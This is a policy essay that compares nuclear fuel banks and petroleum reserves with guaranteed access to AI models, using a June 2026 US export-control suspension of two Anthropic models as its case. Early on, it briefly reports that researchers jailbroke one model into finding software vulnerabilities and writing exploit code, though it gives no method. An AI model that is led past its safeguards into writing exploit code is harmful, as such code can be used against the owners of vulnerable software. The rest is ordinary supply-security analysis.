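# Nuclear fuel banks and strategic energy reserves as precedents for guaranteed AI access

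## Why states build their own supply, and what a guarantee offers instead

A supply guarantee is a commitment that a buyer will still receive a good when its normal supply fails. Governments and international bodies have set up such guarantees for reactor fuel, oil and natural gas, usually after a cut-off or the threat of one. A government without a guarantee it trusts may build its own plants to make something it could buy more cheaply abroad. This national duplication is expensive, and with nuclear fuel it also spreads technology that can make material for bombs. Energy ministries have argued for decades about whether a good enough guarantee would make duplication unnecessary. In June 2026, governments that import artificial intelligence (AI) gained a reason to ask the same question.

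### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying AI model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

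The stated reason was a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had induced Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called this grave and said Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or pull the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports both this account and Anthropic's, which was that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Concern about China may also have been a motive. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that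 officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised this with the company.

It hardly matters to a buyer abroad who was right. A user in Britain lost the service because of a dispute between an American company and the American government that the user had done nothing to cause.

Accounts also differ on how much notice Anthropic had, though customers had none in either version. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* summarises Politico's reporting, which described a frantic 24-hour effort by senior officials to persuade the company first.

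Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it now needs an export licence. Export controls are rules by which a government forbids the supply of a good or service to foreigners or requires a licence for it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other is a rule against supplying military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is an odd basis for cutting off people in other countries, such as Canada, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for extending these grounds to every foreign person.

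It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The department's export bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software does not, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly points out that a user who sends an AI model a question and reads the answer never sees the model's inner workings. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but lawsuits are slow, and an order like this takes effect the same evening.

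Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost it. Firms that had built the model into their software were also exposed, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to check for tools that called it indirectly. Anthropic's older models kept running throughout.

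The order in which access returned, with US organisations first, is at least as instructive as the cut-off. On 26 June Commerce allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change that list "at any time". Four days later the controls were gone, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Mythos 5 for its international partners. Four members of Congress had already asked Lutnick, in a letter of 18 June, what criteria would restore access and who in the administration would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*,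 2026). Anyone designing a supply guarantee has to settle both points in advance.

### Where the two supply chains narrow

Nuclear fuel starts as uranium ore. Mills turn the ore into uranium oxide powder, and a conversion plant turns the powder into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that splits readily in a reactor, but most power reactors need 3 to 5%. Enrichment raises that share by spinning the gas in centrifuges, which separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Enrichment companies sell this service in separative work units (SWU), a measure of the effort involved. The product is low-enriched uranium (LEU), which contains less than 20% uranium-235. A fabrication plant then presses it into pellets and loads them into assemblies built for a particular reactor design.

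Many countries mine uranium, though Kazakhstan alone produces around two-fifths of it. Conversion depends on a handful of plants. Enrichment is the most commercially constrained step and by far the most politically sensitive. Four companies do nearly all of it: Rosatom of Russia, the British-Dutch-German firm Urenco, Orano of France and the China National Nuclear Corporation. The same centrifuges can also make weapons material, so a country that builds an enrichment plant alarms its neighbours even if it only wants a secure fuel supply. Fabrication is less sensitive, but switching a reactor to another maker's fuel assemblies can take years of testing and licensing.

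The AI chain starts with chips. Companies such as Nvidia design them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands sells. Three firms supply nearly all of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Operators install the chips in data centres, which need a lot of electricity. Chips, data centres and power together make up compute. A developer uses compute to train a model, adjusting billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. Running it to produce answers or actions is called inference.

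Most customers buy only inference, sending requests over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models are much harder to take back. But the developers of frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, are few and mostly American. Compute is also concentrated. Nolan cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. The AI supply chain therefore depends on a few suppliers at more points than the uranium chain does, and the June order cut off supply at the last of those points. AI customers also have less time to adjust. A reactor that loses its fuel supplier can run on what is already in the core, often for a year or more, whereas Fable 5 became unavailable on the day of the order.

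The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, thinks nearly every importing country would fail if it tried to duplicate the whole AI supply chain. A frontier developer needs capital, energy, chips, talent and enough revenue to pay for the next round, and Leicht argues that even the most ambitious projects outside the United States and China promise only the capacity America had a year ago. Leicht also worries that such projects fail slowly. A minister who has put several hundred million into a national champion will be tempted to wait another year before admitting failure, and will meanwhile push hospitals and companies towards the inferior product.

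### What a guarantee consists of

Supply guarantees come in very different shapes, from a warehouse of steel cylinders to a paragraph in a treaty. Four questions bring out the differences:

- What does the guarantor promise? It may be a physical stock, a right to buy, or a place near the front of the queue, and the quantity, price and duration all matter.
- Who holds the good? A stock on the supplier's territory remains subject to the supplier's law.
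- Who decides on release? The release rule sets the conditions for drawing on the guarantee and names the person or body that judges whether those conditions exist. Some guarantees create a reserve of last resort, which a buyer may use only after the market and every other arrangement have failed.
- What does the buyer give in return? It could be money, access for inspectors, or an undertaking not to build certain plants.

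On 12 June, a foreign customer of Fable 5 had no promise of continued access. Anthropic held the model under American law, and Lutnick decided on its release using criteria that members of Congress had to ask about. The customer had nothing to offer, because the negotiation was between Anthropic and Washington.

A guarantee also has to fit the risk, and Leicht distinguishes three for countries that import AI. A supplier can overcharge them, by raising prices or withholding its best version from customers who can't easily leave. It can squeeze them, by diverting scarce compute to its own training runs or to customers at home, or by restricting output to keep prices up as an oil cartel would. Or it can cut them off, as Russia did with its gas customers. Against overcharging, Leicht proposes contracts and software that make it easy to change vendors; against a squeeze, inference from many providers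 and places; and against a cutoff, some secure domestic data centres and a second-rank developer, such as France's Mistral, to fall back on.

A supply guarantee mainly addresses the risk of being cut off. It can also help against a squeeze if it reserves a definite amount of compute, though Leicht warns that exporters can always cite a technical constraint that the contract doesn't cover. It does little to prevent overcharging unless it also fixes the price, and competition is a cheaper way to do that.

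Leicht regards a complete cut-off as an extreme step that would be ruinous to the exporter's credibility and its companies for years. The June episode was much milder, with two models cut off for less than three weeks while older ones kept running. If anything, that should worry importers more, because an exporter will hesitate less before a limited cut-off than a complete one.

### The argument in four premises

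The case for offering guarantees in place of national capacity can be put as follows:

1. States duplicate because they fear a cut-off.
2. Someone can store the good, or reliably deliver it during an interruption.
3. The guarantor will perform when performing is inconvenient.
4. The buyer finds the conditions acceptable.

If all four hold, a state that keeps building its own supply is paying for protection it already has. If any of them is false, the guarantee may still be useful, but it won't replace national capacity.

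The suspension on 12 June raised fears in Europe of being cut off. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug the infrastructure they control. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, called on France and Europe to build their own capacity for frontier research. The council cited data sovereignty, talent and economic competitiveness as well as the risk of interruption. A government that wants its own AI industry would still want one even if its access were perfectly guaranteed. The European Commission had also announced its own programme on 3 June, nine days before the suspension, with a target of about €422 billion in investment across chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. Foreign dependence was a large part of the Commission's case for the programme, but probably not all of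 it.

Low-enriched uranium is easy to store because it keeps for years in a steel cylinder. Leicht states that nobody can stockpile AI capability, so a guarantee of inference would have to depend on delivery.

A guarantee therefore depends heavily on who gives it. Suppose Anthropic had signed a contract promising a British hospital uninterrupted service. It would still have switched the model off, because the order came with a threat of prosecution, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. A seller can keep its promise only if its government lets it. Moving the servers would not have helped either. The French council concedes that data centres on French soil would not stop Washington from shutting down an American service. A credible guarantor would have to be the US government or someone holding the good beyond its reach. Washington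 has shown no wish to bind itself. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the June letter had needed no review by other departments, and that developers now know the bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

Conditions are harder to judge from this case, because foreign buyers were not party to the bargain Anthropic made with US officials. As the controls were lifted, the company promised those officials early access to future models, staff to work beside government evaluators, and a significant allocation of compute for testing. A foreign government seeking a guarantee should expect conditions of its own, perhaps including limits on what it may build at home. Some governments will refuse such conditions on principle, however reliable the supply.

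A market with several suppliers reduces the need for national supply or guarantees but may not eliminate that need. In June 2026, customers who lost Fable 5 could switch the same evening to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. But Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so its users had no equal substitute. American suppliers also answer to the same government, so a buyer with contracts at two of them is still exposed to that government's decisions. Mayer Brown noted that on 26 June, the day Commerce partly reopened Mythos 5, another developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

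## Which AI goods can be held in reserve

A guarantor needs either a stock of the good or a sure way of delivering more of it during an interruption. Oil importers rely on tanks and caverns. An AI importer buys several goods at once, including chips, data-centre capacity, inference and sometimes model weights, and some of these keep much better than others. Five tests help to tell them apart:

- The good keeps its value in storage.
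- One unit replaces another, so a buyer can use whatever the reserve contains.
- Buyer and guarantor can measure it, and so can agree on whether the promised amount is there.
- The holder can release it before the buyer runs out.
- It works without further help from the supplier that has stopped supplying.

Crude oil does well on nearly all of these. The US government has stored it in salt caverns along the Texas and Louisiana coast for five decades, as Bove (2026) recounts in *It took the U.S. decades to respond to the 1970s energy shock*. The amount in storage is easy to check. According to Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy*, a release of 3.7 million barrels in one recent week left 289.7 million, the lowest level since 1982. A refinery can use the stored oil without help from the original seller. Oil is weaker on interchangeability. Datta and Amarnath point out in *Securing Energy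 and Stabilizing Prices Through the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* that the reserve leans towards heavy, high-sulphur crude, while American production and newer refining capacity have moved to lighter grades. The reserve is still useful, but probably less so than the number of barrels suggests.

Low-enriched uranium (LEU) also keeps for years, and inspectors can weigh it and check its enrichment. It scores lower on speed and independence because a fabrication plant must first make it into fuel assemblies. That takes months, and the usual fabricator may be the company that has stopped supplying. The reserve is still workable, mainly because the fuel already in the reactor core often lasts longer than fabrication takes.

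The AI goods have a more uneven record:

| Good | Keeps its value | One unit replaces another | Measurable | Quick to release | Works without the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LEU | Yes | Mostly, until fabrication | Yes | Months | Needs a fabricator |
| Chips in a warehouse | For a few years | Partly | Number yes, usefulness roughly | Only with a powered site | Mostly, until they fail |
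| Powered data centre | Site yes, chips no | Partly | Yes | Yes | Only if the supplier's government can't reach it |
| Inference | No | Partly | Yes | Nothing to release | No |
| Model weights | File yes, standing against newer models no | Partly | File yes, ability roughly | Yes, if compute is ready | Yes, with compute |

### Inference, chips and powered sites

A country can't stockpile tokens, the fragments of text developers use to meter a model's work, the way it stores gas before winter. Leicht concludes in *Datacenter Delusions* that any disruption would therefore hurt immediately and leave governments little time to respond. Prepaid credit doesn't help, because it is only a claim on the supplier. On the evening of 12 June, for example, a customer with a million dollars of Fable 5 credit could not have spent it on Fable 5.

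Work that an AI has already finished can be held in reserve. If engineers used Mythos 5 to find a software flaw and repaired it before the suspension, the software stayed repaired. A buyer who fears a cut-off can therefore do some jobs early, such as checking old code or translating an archive. This only works when the buyer knows in advance what the job will be. A hospital, for example, doesn't know what next month's patients will need.

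For everything else, a country has to hold the means of producing inference, starting with chips. A chip in a warehouse barely deteriorates, but it soon becomes outdated. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, assumes that operators replace their chips every four years, and notes that Nvidia has announced a move from releasing new chips every two years to every year.

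A fixed stock also shrinks relative to everyone else's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace continued, a reserve with 1% of the world's capacity today would hold about 0.4% in a year and 0.06% in three. Capacity for running AI agents, measured by an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold. Because the two measures differ, a guarantee of a set number of calculations per second could be met with older chips that run current models poorly.

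Different chips also suit different tasks. Leicht suggests that a specialised training run might need a small number of the newest chips, while older or cheaper ones could handle general inference. A government that buys chips before deciding what it wants to protect may end up with the wrong kind.

Electricity is a bigger obstacle, since chips need a building with power and cooling. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large AI data centre takes 22 months to reach first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. They call these estimates preliminary, especially outside the United States. Even so, a country with stockpiled chips but no data centre would have needed many times the length of the June suspension to build one.

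A powered site without chips ages more slowly and costs far less to hold than one with chips. But its owner would have to buy chips during the crisis, perhaps from the country that caused it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that chip production is replacing power as the main limit on AI companies' expansion. Setting chips aside for an emergency would therefore reduce a supply that is already short, and a large purchase would raise the price for other buyers.

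A usable reserve is therefore a complete data centre with its chips installed. It can respond quickly, but it doesn't make its owner independent for long. Chips break, and Leicht notes that even a country that can run all its own inference must keep importing new chips and new models.

Renting computing capacity abroad avoids the wait for construction, but foreign governments can end the arrangement. Chinese AI developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. A rule from the US export bureau (BIS), in force since 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, 2026). The rule targets China, but it should also worry other customers, because anyone who rents American chips in a third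 country depends on the data centre's owner, the host government and the US government, and any of the three can stop the service.

### Weights, and how fast a stored capability ages

Model weights seem ideal for storage, but a stored model can soon fall behind the frontier. Copying weights costs almost nothing, the copy is as good as the original, and the file doesn't decay. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons and research laboratory, has already run a closed model, OpenAI's o3, on its own Venado supercomputer. In a letter to Congress, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer cites the case as proof that having compute in place early is worthwhile (Lehane, 2026). The letter calls o3 the "then-frontier" model, although the laboratory had announced the arrangement only nine months earlier.

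Roodman's work at Epoch AI can be used to estimate how quickly a stored capability loses value. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives the example of a PhD-level science test on which scoring 75% cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost a few hundredths of a cent, a much steeper fall than the average.

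If the price of AI work falls 13-fold a year, the cost of replacing a stored capability halves about every 14 weeks. A government that set aside the means to do AI work that costs $100 million today could buy the same work for $7.7 million a year later and for about $600,000 after two years.

Other estimates of the price fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at 5- to 10-fold a year. At the 5-fold rate, the $100 million of work would cost $4 million after two years. The same paper cites earlier research that found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another. The rate depends heavily on the task, but if oil prices fell at even the slowest of these rates, an oil reserve would lose more than two-thirds of its value in a year.

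However, a model's price can fall faster than its usefulness. A model that summarises medical records well will still do so in two years, and a low market price doesn't help someone who can't buy during a cut-off. But in cybersecurity, a stored model can become less effective without changing, because a defender with a two-year-old model may face attackers with new ones. For most uses, falling prices favour a small reserve that the holder renews often over a large one bought once.

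The falling price of AI suggests renewing a reserve's weights more often than its chips. Roodman and Bye find that AI is getting cheaper six times faster than compute. If that ratio compares compound rates, compute becomes only about 1.5 times cheaper each year, and most of the remaining fall comes from better models and software. The owner of an old chip can get some of those gains by loading a newer model onto it. The new weights must come either from developers who publish them, whose models trail the best closed ones by some months, or from a closed developer willing to hand over a copy.

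A closed developer has good reason to refuse, because anyone who copies a model's weights gets the whole product and leaves the original in place. A theft of enriched uranium is limited to the kilograms taken, and the owner can see that they are gone. Leicht argues that a country hoping to host closed frontier models therefore needs data centres secure enough for developers to send the models without fear of theft, and that few national building programmes make much provision for this.

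### What idle compute costs

Governments pay to keep oil in the ground, so they might also pay to keep a data centre idle until an emergency. The Carnegie model gives a rough idea of the bill. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider a data centre that draws 100 megawatts (MW), which is large but too small to train a frontier model. They assume that an hour on one of its Nvidia GB200 chips sells for $10 and that the site sells 70% of its hours. At full capacity it earns nearly $200 million a month, which implies roughly 39,000 chips. Keeping it idle for a year would forgo about:

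$200 million × 12 = $2.4 billion

By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, set up a fuel bank in Kazakhstan with $150 million in donations, which covered its costs, including the uranium and 20 years of operation. The idle data centre would forgo more than $150 million in its first month.

The $2.4 billion is revenue, and profit would be lower. An idle site also saves on electricity, though in the Carnegie model the saving is less than 5% of revenue. Rental prices fall as chips age, so later years would cost less than the first. According to its authors, the model's revenue estimates are much less certain than its cost estimates.

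Construction costs provide a check on the $2.4 billion in lost revenue. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. A tenth of that is $3.8 billion up front, about 25 times the fuel bank's budget, and $90 million a year. Adding these costs to the lost revenue would count the same loss twice, because the revenue is what the investment would have earned.

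The difference arises mainly because computing time, unlike uranium, can't be stored. If nobody draws on the fuel bank for ten years, the fuel is still there, and the owner has lost mainly interest and storage costs. But when a chip sits idle for an hour, the output it could have produced in that time is lost.

The cost is much lower if the data centre serves ordinary customers and the government holds only a right to reclaim it in a crisis. Suppose, purely for illustration, that customers accept the risk of interruption in return for a 10% discount, and that the government reclaims the whole site for three months once a decade. The discount costs $240 million a year, and the lost revenue averages another $60 million. The total of $300 million a year is an eighth of the cost of leaving the site idle, but each year's cost is still twice the fuel bank's whole budget.

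Reclaiming computing capacity works best when the displaced work can wait. A developer can pause a training run and resume it later, but a bank can't stop its fraud checks for three months. Some displaced customers will also look for other capacity just when a cut-off has made it scarce.

The reliability of an international guarantee depends partly on whose customers would lose service. If Britain held a right to reclaim capacity in Texas, honouring it would mean switching off American customers to serve British ones. An American government under pressure at home might well prevent that. A right to reclaim capacity in Britain would at least leave the decision to the government that needs the service.

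### Proposals for a strategic compute reserve

Lehane's letter of 26 May 2026 proposed a reserve of this general kind. It asked congressional leaders to secure "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff for running frontier models. Lehane compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, while conceding that the two differ, and argued that models improve within months but new compute takes much longer to build. He also asked for the capacity to be "refreshable", which stored oil doesn't need to be. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the proposal because it sells the models that such a reserve would run, but that doesn't make the argument about construction times wrong.

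In August 2026, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, proposed a Strategic Compute Reserve for the US military (SCSP 2026). The reserve would work less like a stockpile than like the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines commit aircraft for military use in an emergency. The Pentagon would negotiate access to commercial data centres in advance and certify them in peacetime so that they could switch to classified work in a war.

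SCSP's evidence comes from Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. In the campaign's first 38 days, the military's daily token use rose by 4,425%, to a peak of 20 billion. A government that owned enough compute for a 45-fold surge would leave nearly all of it unused in peacetime, which is a strong reason to reclaim commercial capacity instead. Faster access to commercial chips could also cut the time needed to retrain a critical military model from weeks to days, according to Katie Caroll, a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who is quoted in the center's *The US military needs a commercial backup plan for an AI chip crisis*.

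The idea of a computing reserve predates the current shortage. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a consortium lent supercomputers to researchers. *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a blueprint from the US federal research programme NITRD, drew on that experience to describe a coalition of experts and owners of computing resources that the government could mobilise quickly. OODA Loop's *Inspired by COVID-19 HPC Consortium Cabinet-Level National Science and Technology Council's Blueprint* relays the blueprint's comparisons with the air fleet and the merchant marine. Later NITRD plans added access rules approved in advance, and officials rehearsed the arrangement in a tabletop exercise, whose after-action report is dated December 2024. Settling the rules beforehand takes few resources, but foreign customers had no similar arrangement in June 2026.

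The air fleet is a better model than the petroleum reserve because compute is closer to a factory than to a stock of goods. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compares compute to both oil and the capacity to produce steel. The steel comparison is more useful for planning a reserve, because a government worried about steel in wartime wants working mills that it can redirect.

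OpenAI's proposal and SCSP's would both serve the US government. Lehane mentions supporting allies, but the US government would control the capacity, and neither plan gives a foreign hospital or ministry any right to use it. SCSP's version could even leave foreign buyers worse off. If the Pentagon reclaimed commercial data centres during a war, some customers' work would have to move, and overseas customers would have little say in whose work that was.

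### How far compute resembles uranium

The comparison between compute and uranium comes from research on controlling dangerous AI. Nuclear inspectors concentrate on fissile material because it is hard to make and a bomb needs it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that chips offer similar leverage because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, whereas data and algorithms are much harder to control. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), Sastry and colleagues also noted that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the release of a trained model's weights. They therefore mainly borrowed the logic of controlling an input, without claiming that chips and fissile material are alike.

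*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) rejects the comparison more firmly. It argues that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold enriched uranium or plutonium. Compute comes closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result. Above all, trained models are software that people can copy indefinitely, and companies often profit from spreading them widely.

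This is a serious objection to any plan for keeping AI away from determined states, but it has less force for ordinary buyers. The British users who lost Fable 5 could not copy it, because its weights had never left Anthropic's control. Even with a copy, they would have needed a data centre to run it. Washington can't withhold AI from everyone for ever, but it did withhold the best public model from its paying customers for almost three weeks. A supply guarantee would protect buyers against that kind of interruption.

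The closest nuclear counterpart to a data centre is an enrichment plant. Both sell a service by the unit, chip-hours for the data centre and separative work for the plant, and any capacity they don't sell is lost. The plant's product, low-enriched uranium, can be stored in a cylinder for years. A data centre makes something that can be stored only when it trains a model, since inference is gone once the customer has used it, so model weights are the closest AI equivalent to the stored uranium.

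Because model weights can be copied, they are a better reserve good than low-enriched uranium but harder to obtain. A reactor uses up its fuel, so a fuel bank can serve only a few buyers before it needs refilling, and each buyer must come back for more. One file of weights could serve every country with enough compute to run the model. But a guarantor that hands over the file loses most of its leverage over the buyer, who can keep using the model after breaking the conditions of supply. The guarantor can ask for the file back, but it cannot reliably check that the buyer has kept no copy.

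## How buyers lost trust in promises of nuclear fuel

A guarantor that holds the good it has promised has leverage over the buyer, who must trust it to deliver. From the 1950s to the mid-1970s, nearly every country that bought enriched uranium abroad trusted the United States to supply it. American officials wanted to keep these customers but drove many of them away, first by running short of enrichment capacity and then by changing the conditions of export.

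### From international ownership to national sellers

The earliest plans would have eliminated national suppliers. In 1946 a US government committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a United Nations authority that would own all uranium deposits and all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. No country could then have cut off another's fuel. The United States put a version of the proposal to the United Nations as the Baruch Plan. Yudin (2009), in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a survey for the UN's disarmament research institute, recounts how conflicting national aims defeated the idea.

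In 1953, President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal. Governments would keep their own programmes but contribute some of their uranium to a new international agency, which would store it and allocate it for peaceful uses. Eisenhower called this a "bank of fissionable material" (quoted in Rauf, 2015). The agency opened in 1957 as the IAEA, but countries with enriched uranium to sell kept selling it directly to buyers. According to the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), an expert group's report, the United States did supply some research-reactor fuel through the agency in the 1960s. The IAEA held legal title to the fuel temporarily but never had physical control of it.

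The IAEA still had only a small role in 1974, when Mexico and Yugoslavia bought American uranium enrichment services under three-way agreements with the agency. The agreements expressly ruled out any guarantee by the IAEA, as GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted in an early 1975 report.

### The order book closes

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran three enrichment plants and offered foreign customers fuel for the working life of their reactors, on the same terms as American utilities. In 1973 it tightened those terms. Customers now had to sign eight years before the first delivery, instead of giving about a year's notice, and commit to at least ten years of supply. Those needing their first fuel between July 1978 and June 1982 had to sign by 30 June 1974.

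At the end of May 1974, the AEC's Brussels office expected European requests for seven reactors. A month later, Western Europe had asked for 33 contracts. The oil crisis had sped up nuclear programmes, and buyers had begun to doubt that Europe's own enrichment plants would be ready in time. Signed and pending contracts covered reactors with a total capacity of 364,000 megawatts, but the AEC could fuel at most 320,000, and in June it stopped signing contracts.

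The United States made exceptions for Egypt, Israel and Iran because President Nixon had promised them fuel. That left 93 requests in the queue, 78 of them foreign. US agreements with other countries promised "equitable access" to enrichment, which American officials had always explained as first come, first served. Under that rule, Japan, which had applied early, would have received firm contracts for 25 of its 27 requests, and Western Europe for only one of its 33. Officials decided this was unfair and moved six of Japan's contracts to other buyers, five to European customers and one to Puerto Rico's utility. There was a case for doing so, but Japan lost contracts it had applied for in good time because officials had changed what they meant by "equitable".

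In August all 15 American applicants got firm contracts. Of the 78 foreign requests, 45 got contracts that depended on US regulators approving the reuse of plutonium from spent fuel, which would free some enrichment capacity. Nixon promised on 6 August that the United States would supply these customers in any event, and resigned three days later. The AEC also announced that it would sign no more long-term contracts and expected private companies to meet new demand after 1982. GAO found that no company had firmly committed to building a plant.

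The shortage existed largely on paper, because customers had contracted for more fuel than they needed. In the transcript of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Proposed Briefing by DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979), a commissioner asks whether it had been clear that customers couldn't use the fuel as fast as they had contracted for it. William Voigt, who ran uranium enrichment at the Department of Energy, agrees that it had. In 1975 the government, which was the dominant supplier, even let utilities postpone or cancel their orders free of charge. But it turned away new customers for four years, until 1978, partly to honour its existing contracts and partly because successive administrations were trying to privatise enrichment and Congress would not pass the necessary bill.

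### What the Europeans built

America's European competitors were already forming before the closure. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up Urenco in the early 1970s to develop centrifuges together. Each could have secured its supply with its own plant, but not at a competitive price. France led Eurodif, with Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran as partners. Eurodif had a single plant, in France, and each partner invested in proportion to the share of the output it would take. In March 1974, three months before the AEC stopped signing contracts, its Brussels office reported that European utilities had little interest in American contracts, partly because plans for both ventures were becoming more definite.

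The closure probably helped rival suppliers find customers. GAO warned in 1975 that it might encourage such suppliers, and that the United States stood to lose revenue and influence over other countries' nuclear policies. On 16 July 1974, while the AEC's queue was frozen, a British minister told Parliament that talks among European Community members had led to a resolution on building enrichment capacity within the Community (Hansard (1974)). The law review article *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986) concludes that foreign competition may have been inevitable but that American policy hastened it.

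### New conditions on old agreements

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, and in 1978 Congress responded to the wider danger of nuclear proliferation by passing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. The Act required importing countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards (accounting and inspections) on all their nuclear activities. It also required the president to renegotiate existing cooperation agreements to add stricter terms, including American consent before a buyer reprocessed spent fuel to extract plutonium. Buyers who had already signed contracts now depended on export licences issued under the new rules.

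Shipments to the European Community's fuel-buying agency stalled for three to four months soon after the Act passed. The following year, German utilities began to end their contracts. According to a letter from the Department of Energy (1979) to the licensing commission, the owner of the Philippsburg-2 reactor worried mainly about not knowing when an export licence would arrive, and had no complaint about the department's quality or punctuality. By July 1979, the owners of six German reactors and one Spanish reactor had ended contracts worth about $1 billion. The German business went to Urenco and the Spanish to Eurodif.

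These customers gave up a cheaper product. The American price was $88.65 per separative work unit, and Voigt estimated that the European suppliers charged $20 to $30 more. A reactor of 1,000 megawatts needs about 100,000 units a year, so the switch cost roughly:

100,000 × $20 to $30 = $2 million to $3 million a year

Distrust explains only part of this. When a commissioner suggested that the Germans were really trying to keep Urenco's order book full, Voigt conceded that their government had put pressure on them. Spain was a partner in Eurodif. Voigt also had a reason to blame licensing, since he was selling the fuel and wanted the commission to issue longer licences. Still, he had spoken to the utilities individually and found that they were genuinely worried about exports. One had told him that it was legally required to produce electricity, and that failing to do so could lead to a lawsuit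 or even prison.

Voigt's remedy was a five-year export licence, to match the length of the commitments in the department's new contracts, so that buyers would know their permission to ship lasted as long as their order. He was trying to solve the same problem that Anthropic's customers faced in June 2026, when the seller was willing to supply them but the government would not allow it.

### Iran's share of Eurodif

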